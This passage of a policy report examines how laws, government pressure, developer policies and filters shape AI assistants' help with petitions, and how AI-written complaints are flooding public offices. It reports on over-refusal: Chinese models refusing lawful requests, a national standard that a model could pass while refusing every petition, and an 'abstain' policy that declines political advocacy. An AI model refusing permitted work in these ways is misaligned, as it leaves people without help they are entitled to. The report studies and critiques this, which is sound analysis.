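The first bank holds questions that a model should refuse. They cover 17 of the 31 risks, including subversion, harm to the national image and several kinds of discrimination. The second holds questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. In another test, on at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks.

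The 5% limit is meant to prevent excessive refusals. Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, so a model that turns down a lawful wage petition refuses more than the standard calls for. But the second bank doesn't have to cover petitions or complaints, so a model could refuse every petition and still pass. This may help explain how the Chinese-developed models in Liu and colleagues' experiment could refuse so many lawful requests about China while their makers comply with the rules.

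The standard also restricts training data. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes content harming the national image, and it must filter all the data it does collect. A website of petitioners' complaints about officials could exceed the 5% limit, which would leave the model with fewer real complaints to learn from.

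Chinese standards with "GB/T" in their number are formally recommendations, but this one supports the registration of public services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University question how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

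### Court orders, demands and pressure elsewhere

Other governments have mostly reacted to particular answers. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, insulted President Erdoğan and the founder of the Turkish republic in public replies on X. An Ankara court blocked some of its content, and the chief prosecutor opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) puts the number of posts at about 50.

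A second Turkish order, reported that September, covered Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reports that nobody had yet applied it and that Grok was still accessible. Both orders concern public posts, so they would not stop someone in Turkey from drafting a complaint in a private chat. The criminal investigation could have a wider effect if it leads a developer to train its model to avoid Turkish politics altogether.

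In February 2024 a user published an answer from Google's Gemini stating that some experts had described Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A junior minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. A week later India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indians, though the same minister conceded that it wasn't legally binding. The ministry dropped the permission requirement within about two weeks. Around the same time, Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India, but it was doing so in other countries as well, so the advisory may not have been the reason.

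In July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). The order restricts only what agencies buy, not what companies sell to the public. But a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to train one model that satisfies the order than to maintain two.

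The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. His announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, lists ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having put Trump last, but not Microsoft's chatbot. Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies choose or censor inputs, cited the state's consumer-protection law and raised the possibility of their losing a federal protection from liability.

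No court had ordered the companies to hand anything over, and a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which the First Amendment generally protects. Answering such a letter can still be costly. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the letter as part of a pressure campaign and notes that Bailey was in effect complaining that chatbots censor too little on the subject of Trump.

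In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, published for comment a proposed new interpretation of a law it already enforces (FTC, 2026). Under this interpretation, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its model's output to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that a company could comply by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that its model puts other aims ahead of what users expect. The proposal does not cover ordinary errors or blocks on illegal content, according to another firm, Spencer Fane (2026).

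The proposal also concerns the balance between federal and state power. The executive order behind it directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and singled out a Colorado act (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

A rule like this could help petitioners. If a developer secretly trained its model to soften complaints about one party's officials, it would have to disclose that or stop. But the FTC would also have to judge which political answers are accurate, and its members are political appointees. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that this violates the First Amendment and that the rule's vague wording would make it easier for officials to informally pressure developers. The law scholar Clay Calvert adds in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that all but one of the FTC's examples of distortion are hypothetical.

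Informal pressure is the hardest kind to trace. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In November 2025 Anthropic described how it trains Claude to treat opposing political views alike. Sacks can't have prompted that training, which began in early 2024, well before his accusation. He may have influenced how prominently the company advertised it.

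Anthropic also added instructions for Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, according to Roytburg. This is sensible for Claude's own answers, but a user who asks for a petition is asking for persuasive rhetoric. If a model applied the instruction to drafts as well, it could turn the daughter's campaign for the advice centre into a balanced summary of the council's budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness and rarely refused. That is reassuring about equal treatment, but the test doesn't measure how good a petition is.

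### The rules that developers publish

Many developers publish both a description of how the model should behave and a usage policy for customers. The two documents can differ on whether the daughter's campaign is acceptable.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 list political campaigning and lobbying among the prohibited uses. A literal reading could cover asking a council to change its mind. Yet the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience and ruled out only attempts to manipulate particular people or groups. The models seem to follow the Model Spec, the more permissive of the two. GPT-5.5 refused none of the requests about democracies in Liu and colleagues' experiment, even when the user wanted to organise a protest.

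Anthropic removed a similar conflict in September 2025, when it narrowed a broad ban on lobbying and campaign content. Its revised policy still prohibits deception, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the model should weigh political freedom against other values, including the rule of law and legitimate authority. This gives Claude more room for judgment, but a petitioner in Thailand can't predict from the constitution how Claude will treat a request that is legal in most countries but a crime in hers.

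DeepSeek's terms put its own service under the law of mainland China. But DeepSeek also releases its models' weights under a licence that allows nearly any use, so an American company can run the same model under American law. The service terms then no longer apply, although any limits DeepSeek trained into the model remain.

According to the Oversight Board, all six developers in its study tell users not to break local law. The Board found it unclear how AI companies deal with local laws that violate human rights. A user in Bangkok who wants to petition for a change to section 112 therefore can't find out in advance whether the developer would let its assistant help her or defer to the law.

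Published rules on legal advice could affect more people. OpenAI's 2025 policies also prohibit tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. The woman in Leeds wants help with a form that the government expects people to complete without a lawyer, but a cautious model might treat a question about her two missing points as a request for legal advice and give her only general information.

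### When the operator is the government

An operator can have good reasons to limit what an assistant will discuss. A benefits charity, for example, may not want its chatbot to discuss divorce. The operator's interests conflict more with the user's if the operator is also the office that the user wants to challenge.

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions ran a chatbot with instructions to explain decisions politely, use only official pages and never comment on individual cases. Each rule is defensible. If the woman in Leeds asked how to challenge her refusal, she would probably get the correct deadline and a link to the form, but she would not learn that the assessor had overlooked her trouble with dressing. The rules could therefore protect the department from a good appeal even if everything the chatbot told her was true.

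The known failures of government chatbots are mostly plain errors. New York City launched a chatbot for businesses in 2023, and journalists at The Markup found the following spring that it gave false legal advice, including that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. These errors didn't protect the city from complaints. Alaska's AVA is closer to the Leeds example, since the court system that runs it stops it from reviewing documents or advising on cases. But a court is supposed to be neutral, while a benefits department is a party to the dispute.

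A direct test would take little work. Testers could write twenty refusal letters, each containing a known mistake by the department, and give them to both the department's chatbot and an independent assistant built on the same model. They would then check whether each reply gave the deadline, explained the right to a tribunal, identified the mistake and said where to get independent advice. If only the department's chatbot missed the mistakes, the likely reason would be its instructions or the pages it was allowed to use.

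Developers can limit what operators do. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look elsewhere. It doesn't have to say why. This modest protection could matter a lot in practice, because users get an open refusal instead of a deflection. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the operator's instructions above the user's and below OpenAI's own rules, so a user's protection depends on what OpenAI's rules forbid. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has no developer above it to enforce such rules.

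### Filters and blocked countries

Filters look for banned words or types of content. The Chinese standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Providers must also check what users type and announce that they will take measures such as suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content.

A keyword filter blocks text containing certain terms, whatever they mean in context. If the builder writes that the contractor stopped paying him on 4 June, a crude filter might block the letter because that is the date of the 1989 Tiananmen killings. He would see an error message with no explanation and might conclude that wage complaints are forbidden. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin answers on sensitive subjects and then delete them. They at least knew that a filter had removed the answers, whereas a refusal trained into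 the model looks like any other answer.

Filters are the easiest limit to remove because they sit outside the model, but running a model on one's own phone doesn't always avoid them. Under the Chinese standard, providers of models that run on phones must build in a keyword filter and update its list whenever the phone is online.

The broadest limit is making an assistant unavailable in a whole country. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in mainland China, and China's 2023 measures on generative AI let authorities block foreign services that break the rules. Users there would need a tool that disguises their location, which may itself be illegal. Actions by democratic governments can also lead to a service being withdrawn. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority acted against OpenAI over privacy, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. Anyone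 there using it to draft a tax appeal lost that help, although nobody had objected to such appeals.

### Disclosure, human rights and local law

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish the requests they get from governments to change a model's output, at every stage from training to the finished service, and explain how they responded. It also recommends that companies publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, check whether restrictive laws have unintentionally influenced their models, and tell the businesses that build on their models what they find.

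The recommendation that would help petitioners most is to tell users whether a refusal resulted from a law, a company rule, a formal request or informal pressure, and which country was involved. The builder could then distinguish a legal danger from a company's caution, and decide whether to revise his letter or switch to another assistant.

A notice telling users what has been restricted would work for filters, explicit rules and blocked countries, because the company knows what it did. It would work much less well for training data, since nobody can trace one bland paragraph to the state newspapers that influenced it. If the model invented the notice, it would make things worse, because models often cite rules they don't follow. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, who helped to lead the Board's research, accepts that inadequate checks by companies, without any deliberate censorship,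 could explain many of the refusals. Regular testing would help more with those refusals than a list of government requests.

The Board bases its case on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. The UN committee that interprets the treaty holds that laws punishing criticism of the authorities are incompatible with it. But the treaty binds only states, and only those that have joined it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined.

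The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies, but no court enforces them. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting demands should "seek ways to honor" human rights, which is much weaker than a duty to break the law. Under Principle 19, a company's responsibility also covers harm linked to it through business partners. In the Board's view, a developer should therefore help its customers understand when government pressure affects the answers they pass on.

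Companies still have serious reasons to obey local law. A company with staff in Istanbul can't ask them to go to prison for its principles. If it leaves Turkey, people there lose its help with tax appeals as well as with jokes about the president. Elected parliaments also pass laws on speech, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, and it isn't obvious that a company in California should choose which of these laws to obey. Refusing a request may sometimes also keep the user out of court.

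These arguments support obeying a law where it applies, but not training a model to refuse the same request everywhere. The Board points to geo-blocking, in which social media companies hide a post in the country whose law forbids it and leave it visible elsewhere. A developer could similarly apply a filter only to users in Thailand and tell them that Thai law is the reason for it. The group in Brisbane could then get its flyer about the Thai king.

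Geo-blocking relies on knowing where the user is, and a government could respond by demanding more than a local filter. Geo-blocking also wouldn't help the builder if his own government's rules caused the refusal. But it keeps one country's law from silencing people in another, and a developer can remove the filter the day the law changes, without retraining the model.

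## What happens when public offices receive many AI-written requests

An official still has to read and answer each letter that an AI assistant helps write, and answering has not sped up nearly as much as writing. This gap can flood public offices, either because more requests arrive or because each one takes longer to answer.

### Minutes spent writing and minutes spent answering

Suppose a small complaints team has 12 staff hours a day for replies. Ten complaints arrive each day, and each takes three hours to write and one hour to answer. Then people start using AI assistants, and writing a complaint takes ten minutes. More people complain, or the same people send longer letters that cite six laws when one would be enough, and staff have to check all six.

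| | Complaints a day | Minutes to answer each | Minutes needed | Left over each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| More complaints | 15 | 60 | 900 | 3 |
| More complex complaints | 10 | 90 | 900 | 2 |
| Both | 15 | 90 | 1,350 | 7 |

In the last row, the backlog reaches 140 complaints after twenty working days. The public now spends two and a half hours a day writing complaints, down from thirty, while the team's work has more than doubled. The remedy also depends on the form of flooding. A limit of one complaint per person might help in the second row's case but would not help in the third.

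Until May 2026, the most submissions the city of Sydney had received on one development application was 800. Then the operator of a go-kart track feared losing its lease and appealed to the track's fans, who used AI to send 3,682 submissions, almost all in the track's favour. According to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026), the operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read. But the submissions averaged only 94 words, and one person reading at an ordinary speed would finish them all in about 25 hours. Either the 45 days included a lot of logging and summarising, or the operator was exaggerating.

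### How researchers found 84 cases

To find the 84 cases in their dataset, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model search the web for services that might be affected. The search covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries and produced 2,288 candidates. For almost all of these, they used further model calls to gather and review evidence, and one of the researchers then approved or overruled each recommendation.

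Each case needed an official or other credible source who blamed AI, a plausible way for AI to make the request easier, and evidence that demand had changed accordingly. Fewer than 4% of candidates passed, mostly because nobody had publicly blamed AI.

Officials did so in 58 of the 84 cases. In the other 26, only outsiders such as journalists did. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Complexity may be overrepresented, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a ten-page letter but can't tell whether a chatbot filled in a tick-box form.

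The design can't show how common flooding is. The search looked only for positive cases, so a service missing from the dataset may be coping well, or may be overwhelmed without anyone having said why. The design also can't show whether AI caused the flooding, because only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those, demand started rising before ChatGPT came out.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI didn't cause the increase in letters, officials and journalists in many countries must have made the same mistake independently. But these officials and journalists read the same news, so their judgments are not very independent. Blaming AI is also convenient for an overworked office because it puts no blame on the staff. Officials can reliably describe the letters, but they know less about why more people are writing.

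### The Housing Ombudsman

The growing caseload of England's Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from other causes. The office accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020–21 and over 13,000 in 2025–26, and it expects a further 60% increase this year (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). *AI agents are flooding government services with their requests* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, lists the office first among its examples of growth since ChatGPT. It reports that complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000, though the second number looks like a count of decisions.

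The growth started earlier and has other likely causes. The BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'* reports that investigated complaints rose from 1,111 in the year to March 2020 to 6,380 in the year to March 2025, and that the ombudsman called repairs the "single biggest driver".

A rise in complaints at the end of 2022 could reflect any or all of three events. In October, tenants gained the right to go straight to the ombudsman, without first approaching an MP or councillor or waiting eight weeks. In mid-November, a coroner found that mould in a social flat had killed two-year-old Awaab Ishak, and the case was national news for weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

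AI may still be adding to the number of complaints. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) expected both tenants and landlords to use it more in complaints. But nobody has published an estimate of how many tenants' complaints AI helped to write.

### Banks, courts and councils

Sizov also reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have grown fivefold since 2022. If AI drafting explained all of that growth, AI would have to write about 80% of complaints by the end of the period. Liang and colleagues put AI's share of the text at under 18% in August 2024. The share has probably risen since, and their sample covered only complaints with a written account, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else caused much of the growth. One possible cause is the credit-repair industry, which has long used templates to send disputes about credit reports in bulk. AI could also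 have prompted people to complain without writing the complaint for them.

The evidence is more direct in Germany, where social courts hear disputes about benefits and pensions. Some of these courts reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and largely attributed it to AI-generated claims, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that the claimants win more often than before.

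In Britain, appeals against benefit decisions have risen by more than 60% since 2022, according to Computer Weekly, which cites Schmitz's online dashboard. That figure means little without the number of refusals, because appeals also rise when more people claim and the department refuses more claims.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints about English councils and care services in 2025–26, 33% more than the year before. The rise was the steepest in a decade and covered every service area. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* also describes record demand. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about letting agents, firmly attributes a 58% increase last winter to a new law on renters' rights, according to Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints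 about letting agents* (2026). A change to one law wouldn't produce a rise across every council and care service, so AI is a more plausible cause there than for the letting-agent complaints, though the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's announcement doesn't name a cause.

British council staff describe both forms of flooding. Newport City Council, in Wales, reports a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, from November 2026, reports that complaints to public bodies have grown in number and length while budgets have not. Some of these complaints cite sources that don't exist or don't apply, and staff spend time looking for them.

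British members of parliament (MPs) help constituents with individual problems, work known as casework. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) argues that the growth of casework is stopping MPs from doing the rest of their job. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) blames AI for an overwhelming surge in Parliament's correspondence and notes that the press criticises MPs who use AI to answer it. Neither gives a figure for how much of the correspondence AI wrote.

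The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees the British law on information requests, says requesters' use of AI "may explain" why many authorities received more requests in 2025, as quoted in The MJ, a magazine for council managers. The regulator is more definite about the quality of requests. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* quotes its description of requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", some of which also misquote the law.

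### Claims that used to go unmade

Requests can increase without anything being wrong with them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) explains that many public services have relied on friction to ration access, and that people who would have objected or complained gave up because the process took too long or needed expertise. Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, adds that officials have treated the effort of writing a claim as a rough sign of sincerity and need, often wrongly. The woman in Leeds can't grip a pen for long, so whether she completes a long form depends more on her arthritis than on her honesty.

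The Housing Ombudsman's decisions give some idea of how good the extra claims are. According to its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*, it made 30% more decisions that year than the year before, and the share it upheld fell only from 73% to 71%. For every 100 decisions in the first year, 73 of them upheld, there were 130 in the second, with about 92 upheld. The 30 extra decisions therefore added about 19 upheld complaints, a rate of roughly 64%. If none of the extra complaints had been upheld, the overall rate would have dropped to 56%.

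This is only a rough check, because the ombudsman counts findings, and one complaint can produce several. It also screens complaints before investigating them, and nobody knows how many of the additional complaints involved AI. Still, the great majority of people who complained about their landlords and got a decision had a valid complaint, and an office that treated the increase as spam would have turned them away.

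Valid claims cost money too. Schmitz and colleagues note that the Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If assistants help the remaining eligible people to claim, the department has to find more money or tighten the rules, even if every new claim is correct. When an office has a fixed number of staff, each valid claim also lengthens the wait for other claimants, though it would be fairer to blame the budget for that than the person claiming.

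The objection that AI-written requests flood public offices is much stronger against needless length and complexity than against the number of requests. A tenant with mould in the bedroom gains nothing from sending eight pages on human rights law, and staff who read them have less time for the next tenant's complaint.

### Invented and borrowed names

The go-kart fans seem to have been real people who wanted the track to stay. But sending comments under invented names, or under real people's names without their consent, deceives officials about who supports what. It can also harm the real people named by putting them on public record as supporting something they oppose.

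This kind of deception was possible without language models. When the American telecoms regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had used millions of real people's names without their consent, and one student had submitted more than seven million comments under invented names.

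Language models make mass-produced comments harder to spot. The 2017 campaigns reused sentences, which investigators could search for. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a plan to change Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of those the government received. He then told officials what he had done, and they removed his comments.

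In 2025 the Los Angeles area's air-quality board considered rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them through a campaign service that advertises its use of AI. Staff contacted a sample of the people named as senders, and at least three replied that they had not written the emails. The board narrowly rejected the rules. Three denials don't show how many of the names were false, and a person can forget clicking on a link. It is also unclear whether the emails changed the vote, because the gas industry was also lobbying in its own name.

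Other fraud targets a single decision. Schmitz and colleagues' dataset includes false AI-made medical certificates in Brazilian claims for disability benefit. It also includes a few organised campaigns, notably mass information requests and mass challenges to American voters' registrations. Most of its cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith.

False names do the most damage where officials count comments. An American agency writing a rule must address the significant points in the comments, so if a thousand comments make the same point, it has only one point to answer. An elected board is more likely to be impressed by the number of comments.

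### Fees, forms, staff and other responses

In 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the government had responded to the surge, usually in a small way. It introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. The table compares the main options. Its first two columns mostly follow the analysis by Schmitz and colleagues, and the last adds weaknesses specific to petitions.

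| Response | Speed | Whom it may exclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if the office already takes payments | People with little money | Often illegal for benefit claims; wealthy campaigns simply pay |
| Identity checks | Fast where digital identity exists, otherwise years | People without documents or a smartphone, and those who fear reprisal | A real person can still send a very long text |
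| Length limits | Fast | People with complicated cases, or who can't summarise | Users can have AI split one request into several |
| Structured forms | Months or longer | People whose problem fits none of the boxes | AI can fill them in too |
| More staff | Months, plus training | Nobody directly | Costs rise with demand |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for a single step | People whose unusual case the system misreads | Errors, and legal limits on automated decisions |
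| Payment without an application | Years | People missing from official records | Needs simple rules and good data |

A backlog makes quick measures tempting. Australia's government proposed bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses during a consultation on energy policy. Blocking an address can stop one person from sending hundreds of comments, but it can also shut out everyone else on the same office or library connection. Schmitz and colleagues think such measures will usually contain a surge, but worry that governments will adopt them by default because nothing else is ready in time.

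A narrower measure can sometimes address the cause. In the Netherlands, companies earn fees by filing objections to the official valuations of people's homes. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on some kinds of objection, but homeowners can still object themselves.

The mildest response is advice. In May 2026 the ICO announced guidance that aims to keep information requests open to everyone while keeping the service workable (ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026)). The full guidance, ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, includes wording that authorities can put on their websites. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* repeats this wording almost exactly. The council advises residents to check the final text, ask only for what they want and keep it short, because short requests usually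 get quicker and more accurate answers. Such advice excludes nobody and costs almost nothing. Most people don't want to cause trouble, but advice probably does little to stop those who do.

Giving advice also fits the law. Local Government Lawyer points out that public bodies have to consider complaints and requests properly whether or not AI wrote them. An authority that rejected every text that looked AI-written would break that duty and turn away some people who write that way themselves.

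The Housing Ombudsman is hiring almost 80 more caseworkers. Landlords fund them through an annual fee per home, which has risen from £8.03 to £9.64, so complainants don't pay for them directly. The office hopes to resolve 80% of cases within a year. If demand grows by 60% again, it will need to hire again.

It can also answer many complaints at once. In 2024–25 it gave 93 landlords "wider orders", which require them to fix the underlying problem for other tenants as well as the one who complained. This is close to mySociety's recommendation to turn private benefits into collective ones. If two hundred tenants in the same block have damp walls, one order to repair the roof helps them more than two hundred separate letters, however well an assistant writes them.

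Loosemore proposes a larger change. With people's consent, the government would use what it already knows about them to offer them what they are owed, and would ask them to correct any mistakes. *When AI floods government services*, from TNO Vector in the Netherlands, also suggests paying some benefits automatically. This works well for a state pension, which depends on age and past contributions. Loosemore concedes that a machine would need firm rules, which leave less room for judgment. Automatic payment would not work for the woman in Leeds, because no government database records whether she can lift a pan of water.

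### Identity checks for people who fear reprisal

An identity check looks like the least harmful of the fast responses, since it takes an honest petitioner only a few minutes. It lets an office limit how many requests one person sends and makes invented names much harder to use. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity into their most exposed services, and note that more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it.

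The effect on safety depends on the kind of petition. The woman in Leeds loses nothing, because the department can't award her a benefit without knowing who she is. But a regulator doesn't need a nurse's name to tell her how many patients died on one ward of her hospital. If her manager can find out who asked, she may decide not to ask. Australia's proposal would have affected people like her, because it included a ban on anonymous information requests as well as the fees.

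For the builder in China, an identity check links the letter to a name in a record that the police can search. Many of the county forums in Chen and colleagues' experiment already required a phone number. A government that wants to know who is complaining can also cite the volume of AI-written requests as its reason for tighter checks, and outsiders would struggle to prove that this was a pretext.

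As a technical compromise, the office could count real people without learning their names. One body checks the petitioner's documents and issues a digital token, and a second body accepts the token as proof that a real resident is writing for the first time. With the right cryptography, neither body can link the token to the person, even if they compare records. TNO works on this kind of privacy technology and on digital identity.

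The token protects the nurse only if she uses it correctly and leaves identifying details out of her text. It would protect the builder less, since the same state would run the system and he can't inspect it. Where people have good reason to fear the authorities, an office would do better to accept anonymous complaints and judge them by whether it can confirm the facts. It can group duplicates without knowing anyone's name.

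### When AI reads the complaint

An office that receives AI-written text can use AI to read it. So far, most governments have used such tools for single steps, such as sorting comments on a local plan by whether they support it. Staff cuts and large numbers of requests both put pressure on offices to automate more. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was talking about the department's AI in general, but the same problem could arise with petitions.

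If a model decides what a complainant gets, it might favour people who write well. Here are two invented versions of one complaint:

> They took $35 off me for nothing and nobody will sort it.

> My account was charged a $35 fee in error, and my requests for a correction have gone unanswered.

Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (November 2026) tested whether such differences matter. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. Two were general models from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option.

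Styles that suggested an older, better educated or better-off writer did slightly better, but in this test no group was more than half a percentage point more likely to get money than the group it was compared with. The facts mattered far more. The gap between a version with a documented bank error and one in which the customer was at fault was at least 49 times the largest gap between styles.

Individual decisions were less stable than those averages suggest. When GPT-4o-mini judged two versions of the same complaint, it awarded money to only one of them 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. These rates are low partly because most complaints got no money in any style. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of its decisions, so if one version of a complaint won money, another version had about a 22% chance of getting none (half of 3.8% is 1.9%, and 1.9 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 0.22). The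 same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5-mini.

Some of the rewrites accidentally changed a fact, which could have caused part of the disagreement. Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged 3.3% as materially different from the original, and the other flagged 11.7%. Among the rewrites that passed the check, GPT-4o-mini still disagreed with itself nearly as often as before.

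Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, and the model remained just as sensitive to the facts. But with Jev it reversed the age and education gaps, so styles that had been favored now did worse. The rewriting didn't make individual decisions noticeably more consistent for either system. Even taking a majority vote over three styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

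The study doesn't compare the models with people, so it is hard to say whether an office should worry. Two caseworkers might disagree about the same letter more than 6% of the time, and Shin and colleagues found that people also respond to polished writing. Both OpenAI models are small and were no longer new when Priest tested them. The study also measures only consistency, so a system could give every version of a complaint the same wrong answer and still get a perfect score.

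As a safeguard, an office could still have the system judge each complaint in several wordings and send it to a person whenever the answers differ. With GPT-4o-mini, 14.6% of complaints got mixed answers on money across the 36 styles, so staff would read roughly one in seven, and fewer if the office tried only a handful of wordings. Staff would also need to read a random sample of the complaints that got the same answer every time, to catch mistakes the system makes consistently.

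## How far an assistant should help, tested on five cases

Before a petition reaches officials, a developer has to decide how far its assistant should help anyone write one. Four policies cover most of the disagreement, and there is a serious argument for each.

### Four positions

Under a "write on request" policy, an assistant would write any lawful petition the user wants and leave the judgment to her. The main argument for this policy is autonomy. The petition is her speech, she lives with the result, and people with money can already hire someone to write what they ask for. xAI comes close to this view, as the Oversight Board notes that the company's published rules aim to "maximize" user control. OpenAI leans the same way when it writes that no idea is inherently off limits. The best objection is that a choice is only hers if she knows what she is choosing. The neighbour in Leeds with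 a partial PIP award, for example, may not know that asking for more puts her existing award at risk.

Under "write and warn", the assistant writes the draft and explains the risks. This gives users the information they need to make a real choice, but warnings also deter people, and a model gives much the same warning to everyone. In the example of ten workers who each wait for others to sign, a warning that scares off the second worker leaves the list at one name. If a government jails a few organisers, warnings from foreign chatbots could then spread the fear without any further effort by the government.

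Under "inform only", the assistant explains the rules, deadlines and arguments on each side, and says who else can help, but drafts nothing. Alaska's court chatbot works roughly this way. One reason for the policy is that models make mistakes about law, and people may sign drafts that contain them. It also stops one company's model from supplying the arguments in millions of political texts. Its weakness is that many claimants can't turn a page of rules into a letter, so it is most useful to people who need little help, such as a retired teacher.

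"Abstain" means helping with personal matters and declining political advocacy. No big developer defends this in full, though OpenAI's usage policies come close if one reads their ban on campaigning and lobbying literally. The best argument for abstaining is that a company with hundreds of millions of users would otherwise be involved in every campaign, which would give governments a reason to pressure it. But refusal hurts a tenants' group more than a trade association, which has staff to write its submissions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" among the ways a model could steer its users. The summary of the company's August 2026 update in *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions no change on this point.

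### One policy for millions of people

A scribe who turns a client away affects one person, who can go to another scribe. Suppose instead that 100,000 people ask an assistant for help with a risky public petition, and that one in a thousand of those who send it will go to prison. Each user faces a risk of 0.1%, which many would accept for a chance of getting four months' wages. But if they all send it, the developer can expect 100 of them to be imprisoned. Refusal therefore looks responsible to the developer, even though it looks patronising to the user.

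The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But refusing all 100,000 requests would also stop 99,900 petitions that would have put nobody in prison. Whether that is justified depends mainly on who should decide. The case for letting the user choose is strong if she alone bears the risk, and weaker if other people's names are on the petition.

It is also hard to notice when an assistant refuses too much. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. A developer may therefore hear about a petitioner who went to prison but not about the thousands who gave up after being refused help.

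### What lawyers and human-rights workers do

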